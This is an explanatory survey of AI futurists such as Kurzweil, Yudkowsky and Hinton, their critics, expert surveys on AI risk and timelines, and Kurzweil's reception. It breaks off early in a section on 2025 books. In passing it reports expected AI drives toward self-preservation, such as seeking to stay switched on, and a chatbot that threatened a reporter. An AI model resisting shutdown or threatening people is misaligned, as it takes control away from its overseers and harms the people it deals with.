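# Prominent AI futurists and their critics in public debate

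## Who are the AI futurists and their critics, and what do they disagree about?

An AI futurist is a public figure known for claiming that artificial intelligence will soon transform human life. Some welcome the change and others fear it. Their critics dispute the forecasts, the reasoning, the motives or the choice of subject. The argument began about sixty years ago, and for most of that time it was among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers. By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies had joined it.

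### From I. J. Good to the company heads

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the central idea in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

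The loop continues only if each improvement, on average, makes at least one further improvement possible. If new ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get cleverer, or if computing power runs short, the process levels off. Much of the technical argument since 1965 has been about this condition.

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called what would follow the Singularity, a point after which technical change is too fast or too deep to foresee, and the name stuck. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership with a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the merging of people with AI around 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, complained in 2007 that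 these writers were using one word for incompatible things. Kurzweil extends smooth curves of technical progress past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, whereas Good expected a sudden jump and Vinge thought nobody could extend the curves past that point. Yudkowsky later became the best-known person warning about the dangers of AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made an academic case for the same concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

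The people building AI systems then adopted the term "Singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk made a similar claim the same month. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its "foothills". Vinge used the term for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, but those who say it has begun still make forecasts.

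Superintelligence and transformative AI are weaker or narrower ideas than the Singularity. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, which could happen without superintelligence or a runaway loop. So a critic can reject the Singularity and still expect AI to be transformative. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, falls somewhere between superintelligence and transformative AI, and its definition changes from one survey to the next.

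### What the dispute is about

AI futurists and their critics disagree partly about dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Few forecasters outside that circle commit to a date so near.

The size of AI's impact is a separate question. Nate Silver, the American statistician, devised a "Technological Richter Scale" on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts where AI would rate on this scale by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Good's "last invention" would rate 10,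 and the panel gave most of its probability to lower levels.

People who agree on when the change will come and how large it will be still disagree about whether it would be good or bad. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with the machines, while Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One forecaster can hold both expectations, and the institute's panel associates faster progress with both greater risks and greater benefits. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the next round, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the same panel considered a ten-year jump in life expectancy from rapid progress.

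The last disagreement, which no forecast could settle, is about whether speculation about AI's future deserves the public's time. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, want policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and work on the ones the public already worries about. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running survey of AI researchers, answers this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than one official's unstated guess.

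Futurists who warn about AI are closer in their views to hopeful futurists than either group is to most critics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That estimate makes sense only if machines may soon outthink people, a premise Altman and Kurzweil share. The title page of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also warns about AI, alongside Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company heads fit both groups. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower development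 and Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

### Three camps of critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that systems trained mainly to predict text reason unreliably and that making them larger will not fix this. He concludes that the advocates' predicted dates depend on a method that cannot meet them. He still expects AI to become more reliable and useful, but gradually, without a single moment of arrival.

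In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, meaning that the programs string together likely words without understanding them. They and like-minded critics argue that warnings of extinction and promises of abundance are both hype that serves powerful companies. In their view, such claims make a company's product look more powerful than it is and draw attention away from biased output, underpaid labour and the concentration of money in a few firms. Hinton's sincerity does not answer their objection, which is about who gains when the public believes him.

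Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but only as fast as organisations, laws and habits could adapt. They can accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still deny that society will be unrecognisable in five years.

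The camps would need different evidence to change their minds. A system that reasoned reliably across unfamiliar problems would weaken Marcus's case but barely affect Narayanan and Kapoor's. Fast upheaval in ordinary workplaces would weaken theirs. Neither development would require Bender and Gebru to give up their argument about power. The camps also disagree about method. Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which set up the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. O'Donovan and colleagues, who borrow the phrase "normal technology" from Narayanan and Kapoor, object to asking researchers for predictions at all.

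### How typical are the famous voices?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two extreme estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Surveys show where other researchers stand between the two, though the results depend almost as much on a survey's wording as on its sample.

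In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the early polls on the subject and noted that some people still dismissed it as science fiction. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

The best-known estimate of AI's risk to humanity comes from an October 2023 survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.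 The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Across the survey's differently worded versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

About 68% of the same respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). More than half attributed other people's worries about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding the research. The median respondent gave the intelligence explosion argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

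Their dates were much less stable. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* they put the date at 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event and the answers are 69 years apart, so neither year is reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, adds that researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential may be overrepresented in surveys like this one.

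Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different suspicion, that the survey leaned towards alarm. Grace's defence is good on this point. Activists did not pack the sample, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Still, a forecast from someone who has barely considered the question is not worth much, and Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates.

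A team at University College London asked AI researchers different questions. In June and July 2024, it invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a preprint server to answer a questionnaire, and it published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts every questionnaire that anyone started. It analysed 4,260 responses, a rate of about 4%, compared with 15% for Grace's survey. Three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

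The central, open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Coders sorted 3,718 answers by topic, and no topic dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The team sees these results as a corrective to the public debate, and Tech Brew (2025) quoted its complaint that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

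The 3% figure shows only that extinction was seldom researchers' main worry, at least in mid-2024. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. A further 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of keeping AI to human purposes, as their main worry. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The survey also found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, and that the two groups' other answers differed too. For example, 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their main worry, against 2% of those who did.

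Field's survey of 111 experts found the same clustering. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an operator could always switch a misbehaving system off. Others expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted caution. Safety researchers were overrepresented in that small sample, but even among its academics the concepts behind the warnings were poorly known: 70% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. (It is the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on.)

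Opinion has since moved towards the advocates, though how far depends on who is asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Many of the 182 people invited already worked on the subject, so that share reflects the views of specialists. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

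The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader and more recent. In April and May 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen, the date by which it is as likely as not falls some years after 2050. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Much of the difference between the two findings comes from how each survey defines AGI. The panel's AGI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, while the Cybernews version only has to match a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks.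 The Cybernews sample is also small. Nearly 40% of it wanted frontier development slowed. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop it.

By comparison, Yudkowsky's near-certainty and LeCun's near-zero are both unusual. Hinton's 10% looks ordinary, but it covers a single decade, whereas the 2023 question had no deadline. Many others share Marcus's doubt about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and in the Cybernews poll 52% still thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary. Answers varied widely in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's questionnaire of 50 Nordic researchers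 and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at one Gothenburg university put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and some declined to give an estimate.

### What "reception" means

The public reception of AI futurists and their critics is distinct from how many experts agree with them, and it includes attention and credibility. Attention is how many people notice a claim. Grace says the first of her surveys was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Credibility is whether an audience thinks the speaker is worth believing, and it varies by audience. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot",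 though the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley.

A claim persuades people when it changes what they expect. Persuasion is the hardest of these to observe, because people who seek out a speaker often already agree. A reader can finish one of Kurzweil's books, think the dates absurd, and still expect more from AI than before. Someone who trusts Hinton completely may not be persuaded of anything new, because they already share his views.

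## How has Ray Kurzweil been received since 1999?

Ray Kurzweil was a successful inventor long before he was a futurist. At 17 he went on American television with a computer he had programmed to compose music. In the 1970s he built a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people, developing a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesiser for it. Stevie Wonder bought one, and their friendship led to an electronic keyboard that sounded much like a grand piano. Kurzweil has a National Medal of Technology and a place in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and his critics seldom dispute that he earned them. They object to the forecasts in his books, above all that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come by 2045. He has hardly changed either date, so when opinion of him has shifted, it has usually been because technology or the size of his audience had changed.

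### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) opened *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by arguing that most forecasters project today's pace into the future and miss the acceleration, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

Kurzweil argued that people use the best methods of one stage to build the next, so each stage comes sooner than the last. In his account, a technology that becomes more useful also attracts more money, which further speeds its development. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and overall growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 could buy. The amount doubled every three years until 1950 and every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors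 on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that plot. Kurzweil counted it as the fifth method in a series that began with mechanical calculators, and expected it to end by 2019 and another method to take over.

Much of the law's appeal comes from the arithmetic of doubling. Lyons (2009), in *I, Robot*, gave Newsweek's readers a simple example. Counting 1, 2, 3, 4 gets to 10 at the tenth step, while doubling (1, 2, 4, 8) gets to 512. Kurzweil's favourite real case is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take 15 years and, as he tells it, had sequenced only 1% of the genome after seven. But its output was doubling every year, and seven more doublings turn 1% into 128%. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), Kurzweil said sceptics still thought they were right in year ten of the project, which finished in 2003.

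Kurzweil applies the same arithmetic to progress as a whole. He says that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This figure can be reconstructed by counting each decade at the speed it reaches at its end. The first decade then brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40 and the third 80, so the total reaches 100 after 25 years and 20,460 after a hundred. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the century brings about 14,800 years' worth, and if each decade counts at its opening speed, 10,230. A worse problem is that progress, unlike calculations per dollar, has no agreed unit, so there is no agreed way to decide that one invention is worth ten years and another a hundred.

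### Three books and two dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and can't tell which is which. He also expects human-level AI to arrive that year. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted the Singularity for 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

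Kurzweil arrived at his 2029 date by estimating progress in hardware and software separately. For hardware, he put the brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. For software, he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its working principles into computers.

Kurzweil says the date he gave in 1999 alarmed people. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he recalls that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people to discuss it, and that they expected the machine he predicted to take about 100 years, not 30. This is his own recollection and it flatters him, but the general picture is right. Markoff (2016) wrote in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion.

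*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made Kurzweil famous well beyond computing. He told the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006) that the book was in its fourth printing and had ranked first on Amazon in both science and philosophy. Reviewers tended to find it more enjoyable than convincing. The physicist Paul Davies wrote in Nature that it was great fun but that readers should be very skeptical of it.

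In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He wrote that the book had won passionate support from a small group and derision from a much larger one, including bloggers who might have been expected to like it. One of them had predicted that everything in the book would come true and that everyone would also get a pony.

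### From profile to backlash

In 2009 Kurzweil was about to reach a bigger audience through a film about his life and another based on his book. Daniel Lyons of Newsweek met him that spring and wrote the harshest profile so far. Lyons reported that Kurzweil gave 70 speeches a year at $30,000 each, took 150 supplements a day in the hope of living until 2045, and wanted to bring back his father, who had died in 1970. A scientist due to teach at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had just co-founded, called it "the single most public midlife crisis" any man had gone through, and asked not to be named. Lyons explained the law of accelerating returns fairly and listed predictions that had failed, but he ended by portraying Kurzweil as totally certain that he would live for ever. In a letter replying to the profile, Kurzweil called this "a complete misquote" and wrote that he had told Lyons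 his chances were good, but that he could catch an incurable disease tomorrow.

*The Singularity backlash* (2009), a futurist's blog post, noted the change of mood within weeks. The futurist thought Kurzweil's version of the Singularity was unlikely but found the new criticism superficial. Critics were attacking Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, which the futurist considered rather safe, when they should have challenged his definition of the Singularity.

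In 2010 the New York Times ran a long, friendly article about the Singularity movement in its Sunday business section. The science journalist John Horgan responded in Scientific American with *Singularity Schtick*, calling the article a puff piece and the movement a cult. He wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his claims or was only selling books, lectures and supplements. That August the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's account of the brain. Late that year John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined Kurzweil's predictions in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

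Major magazines continued to cover Kurzweil after 1999. In February 2011 Time ran a cover story called "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". One passage, copied on a blog as *2045 year man becomes immortal pg3* (2012), describes a Harvard experiment in which mice with age-related damage recovered after researchers gave them telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing but also helps keep cancer cells alive. Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2016) reported that many people thought him a prophet and a few thought him "completely nuts". Its interviewer compared talking to Kurzweil, who was then leading a team of more than 40 people at Google, to chatting with Einstein and Mr Spock.

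Eight of the fuller assessments by outsiders, published between 2005 and 2024, give a rough idea of how much of this writing concerned Kurzweil's argument and how much concerned the man. Four deal mainly with whether his claims are true: Quiggin's, Myers's, Rennie's, and a 2011 essay by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. The Newsweek and Playboy pieces are mostly about Kurzweil himself. Horgan's attack and a 2024 review in the New Republic are about both. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a profile is supposed to be about a person. Still, the writers who took on the claims mostly had scientific or technical backgrounds, and far more people read Newsweek than a biologist's blog.

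### Curves that flatten

Exponential growth in the real world always stops somewhere. Someone who had extended the trend from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected lunar cities by now. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until growth slows. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth seems to take off. Modis calculates that a quantity at the knee of an S-curve has only about a hundredfold growth left. Even Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, thought a singularity unlikely ever to occur, according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010).

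Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one starts as the old one flattens, so their sum keeps rising. This argument requires a successor every time, and Quiggin's 2005 review gave examples where none had appeared. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly, and Quiggin's copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day. He also wrote that no recent biotechnology had done as much for medicine or society as penicillin or the Pill.

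Computing has kept growing exponentially, though not quite as Kurzweil described. He estimates that a dollar buys 20 quadrillion times as much computation as it did 80 years ago, which is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. He expected a new medium to replace the silicon chip, but none has. Instead, engineers ran huge numbers of chips in parallel, and companies spent vastly more on them. His 2001 explanation of the growth included rising investment, so he deserves some credit, but spending can't keep doubling indefinitely.

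Some of the mathematical objections do not apply to what Kurzweil meant by the singularity. In a 2006 essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near", the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that an exponential curve looks much the same from any point along it, and that its "knee" moves when someone changes the scale of the graph. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he had never meant a point where progress becomes infinite. He meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. This justifies the term, but it makes the 2045 date depend on how far ahead people of the time can see, which nobody knows how to measure.

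In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil wrote that the next "20 years" of progress after 2000 would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extended this pattern and concluded that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit. Bess therefore found loose rounding rather than a flaw in Kurzweil's law.

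### Is the brain too complex?

The best-known technical challenge to Kurzweil came in October 2011, when Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough because human-level AI also needs the right software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

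Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They also argued, in a comparison that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

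Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. Allen cited only the 2001 essay, but Kurzweil had written the 2005 book to address such objections, including the slow progress of software and the brain's complexity. He has long answered the objection about the brain by pointing to the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes of information, or some 50 million after compression. In an earlier exchange, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the figure at 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The genome is too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually, so it must specify a process that begins with random wiring and organises itself. Kurzweil infers that the brain's basic design is simple enough for scientists to work out.

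Myers had attacked this inference the year before in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), pointing out that a process can add information as it runs, so the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in a processor, for instance, doesn't reveal how complicated an operating system is. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. In *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010), Kurzweil said that Myers had relied on mistaken press reports of a talk he hadn't attended. Kurzweil said he had given scientists two decades to grasp the brain's principles, not one, and had never proposed to read its design off the genome. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' organisation, compared the two positions and found that the only real disagreement left was whether the genome reveals anything about the brain's complexity.

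AI then developed in a way neither side had expected. The systems that now converse and write software are artificial neural networks, which resemble brain tissue only loosely. Engineers trained them on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain does these things. Something close to Allen and Greaves's third way turned out to be the quick route, and the brain scans Kurzweil expected to need were unnecessary. The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body) came closer when he argued, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), that people can build intelligence without understanding it, although he was thinking of simulated brains.

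Neural networks also suggest that Kurzweil and Myers were each partly right about seeds. The program that trains a network is short compared with the trained network, as Kurzweil would expect. But knowing that program doesn't explain what the network's billions of numbers do, which was Myers's point.

The objection that the brain is too complex is now much weaker against the 2029 date. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Less than a year earlier he had said five to ten years. Hassabis still says that current systems do not learn continuously from experience and can make basic logical mistakes. But the head of a leading laboratory now gives the date that Kurzweil's audience in 1999 thought was some 70 years too early. The objection is stronger against the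 2045 date, because merging people and machines would require engineers to connect hardware to living brains in great detail. They would need much of the understanding that Allen and Greaves said was slow to come.

### Loopholes and faith

Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His first example was a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to be built into people's clothes and surroundings. This was false if taken literally, and if it loosely meant smartphones, it described devices already on sale when Kurzweil spoke. Kurzweil had defended other predictions by interpreting them loosely. When challenged on his forecast that eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes, he replied that some such systems existed and that he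 hadn't said they would be common. By his own count, nearly all his predictions for 2009 had come true or soon would.

Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article, especially its use of the word "foolproof". The magazine then admitted that an editor had inserted the word, which was embarrassing for the magazine but did not change the article's criticism.

Rennie's charge fits Kurzweil's many small predictions better than his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He has a $20,000 bet on that with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, which one of them will lose. The Singularity has no such test. Kurzweil defines it as a "profound and disruptive transformation" in human capability, so in 2045 an optimist and a sceptic could disagree about whether it had happened.

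Others have said that the singularity is religion in disguise. Myers told Newsweek that it was "New Age spiritualism", and Horgan used an old joke about "the rapture of the geeks". Kurzweil himself used religious language in The Singularity Is Near (2005), where he describes evolution as moving towards a conception of God and calls the departure from biology a spiritual undertaking. He defends himself by saying that he extrapolates from measurements anyone can check, such as the price of computing.

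Horgan observed that intelligent admirers don't make the Singularity credible, just as intelligent Catholics don't make resurrection credible. That is fair, but a forecast isn't false because it resembles a religious belief. The criticism works better against Kurzweil's confidence than against his claims. The critical chapter on him in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) finds a motive in his father's death, and objects that he presents the law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, though a trend can't prove that. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who watched him at the 2009 Singularity Summit, thought he mostly answered common misconceptions and avoided his smartest critics, to the audience's delight. He did better in his 2005 book, which spends ten pages on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer following rules doesn't understand anything.

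### Why fellow believers kept their distance

By 2010 some people who expected a Singularity were tired of having Kurzweil as its public face. In *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil*, the Canadian futurist George Dvorsky (2010) wrote that hating Kurzweil had become fashionable. Dvorsky disliked this and attributed it mainly to Kurzweil's success, which had made him known well beyond his early readers, who were already inclined to take such speculation seriously.

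Dvorsky's deeper complaint was that Kurzweil equated the Singularity with accelerating growth in all technologies, whereas most others who studied it meant Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had complained of the same confusion in 2007. The confusion mattered to people who feared that such an explosion might kill everyone, because if the public identified the idea with Kurzweil and then rejected him, nobody would prepare for it. Dvorsky called that outcome "potentially dangerous" and listed other thinkers to read, including Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

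One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* recalled first finding the Singularity on a list of pseudosciences. The encyclopaedia article on the Singularity was full of Kurzweil's quotations and exponential graphs, so the reader dismissed the idea, but still believed that AI was achievable and would matter enormously.

Some of the criticism concerned Kurzweil's business and his speaking style. One of Dvorsky's commenters, who had bought vitamins from Kurzweil, compared him to someone who sells flashlights because a hurricane is coming. Others found his delivery monotonous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with him more seriously. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that Kurzweil sees steady progress with occasional hiccups, while he himself sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" against malice, stupidity and greed.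 Kurzweil's optimism appealed to the public, but it put off people who shared his premises and drew darker conclusions from them.

### Coverage since 2024

Kurzweil's 2024 book came out after chatbots had made his 2029 date look much less strange. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, in The New Republic, credits him with accurate long-range claims about computing power and repeats his remark that an AI now has to dumb itself down to appear human. It criticizes him for showing little suspicion of governments or large companies and for dismissing half a century of growing inequality as a misleading perception. Becca Rothfeld of the Washington Post was harsher about the quality of the book, which she found careless and full of simplifications. Neither review spent much time on whether human-level AI was possible, the question that had occupied Allen and Greaves.

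Much of the popular coverage in 2026 simply repeats Kurzweil's dates. Ta Nea's *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029* (2026) told Greek readers that progress was confirming the 2029 forecast "with mathematical precision", but misdescribed the law behind it as a doubling every two decades. RIA Novosti, the Russian state agency, repeated Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his predictions come true without checking it. Its headline announced the exact date of the end of humanity, although Kurzweil is an optimist. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics column reprinted in Croatia, wrote that not all of Kurzweil's predictions come true, but that they widen people's ideas of what the future might look like.

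When Quiggin reprinted his 2005 review in October 2026, he gave it the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He considers the closing part, on Moore's Law and demand elasticity (how much more of a thing people buy when its price falls), the most relevant to current arguments about AI and economic growth. AI has come much closer to superhuman ability since 2005, contrary to the subtitle's implication that, like fusion, it never gets any nearer. The review's observation that rapid progress in computing need not spread to transport or medicine has held up well.

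Kurzweil expects nanorobots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s and connect the cortex to computers in the cloud. The neuroscientist David Linden has argued that the spaces in the brain are too small for them to move through. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil described a panel on which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that figure as a measure of the work required, but said that accelerating progress would get it done in 25 years. Those 25 years have passed, and nobody has built such a machine. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* (October 2026) was unusual among popular reports in telling readers that such claims were predictions rather than demonstrated capabilities.

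Kurzweil also forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported that he expects this within about a decade. No treatment comes close to doing this in people. Better AI may well find promising drugs faster, but testing whether a drug makes people live longer would still take years. Kurzweil's critics in 2009 and 2010 wrote a good deal about his supplements and his father. Readers do have reason to be careful with this forecast, because he has a personal stake in it as a 78-year-old who has sold longevity products.

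In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up developing a way to link brains to computers with nanoparticles that users inhale through the nose, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). The method would avoid the surgery that Elon Musk's company Neuralink requires. Even if it works, particles that carry signals are much simpler than robots that travel through the brain's blood vessels and extend the cortex.

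## How are today's advocates and critics received?

Critics mostly answered Kurzweil's books with articles. In 2025 critics and advocates published works of similar length within six months of each other, so a fair comparison is possible. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, released a scenario called *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published a book, *The AI Con*, in May, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. Many of their readers had used chatbots that could write fluently on almost any subject, which did not exist when Kurzweil wrote his first books.

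### Two popular books

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by explaining how engineers make modern AI. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its answers improve, rather than writing out what it should do. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the network behaves as it does. When a chatbot threatened a New York Times reporter, for example, its developers had no faulty line of code to correct.

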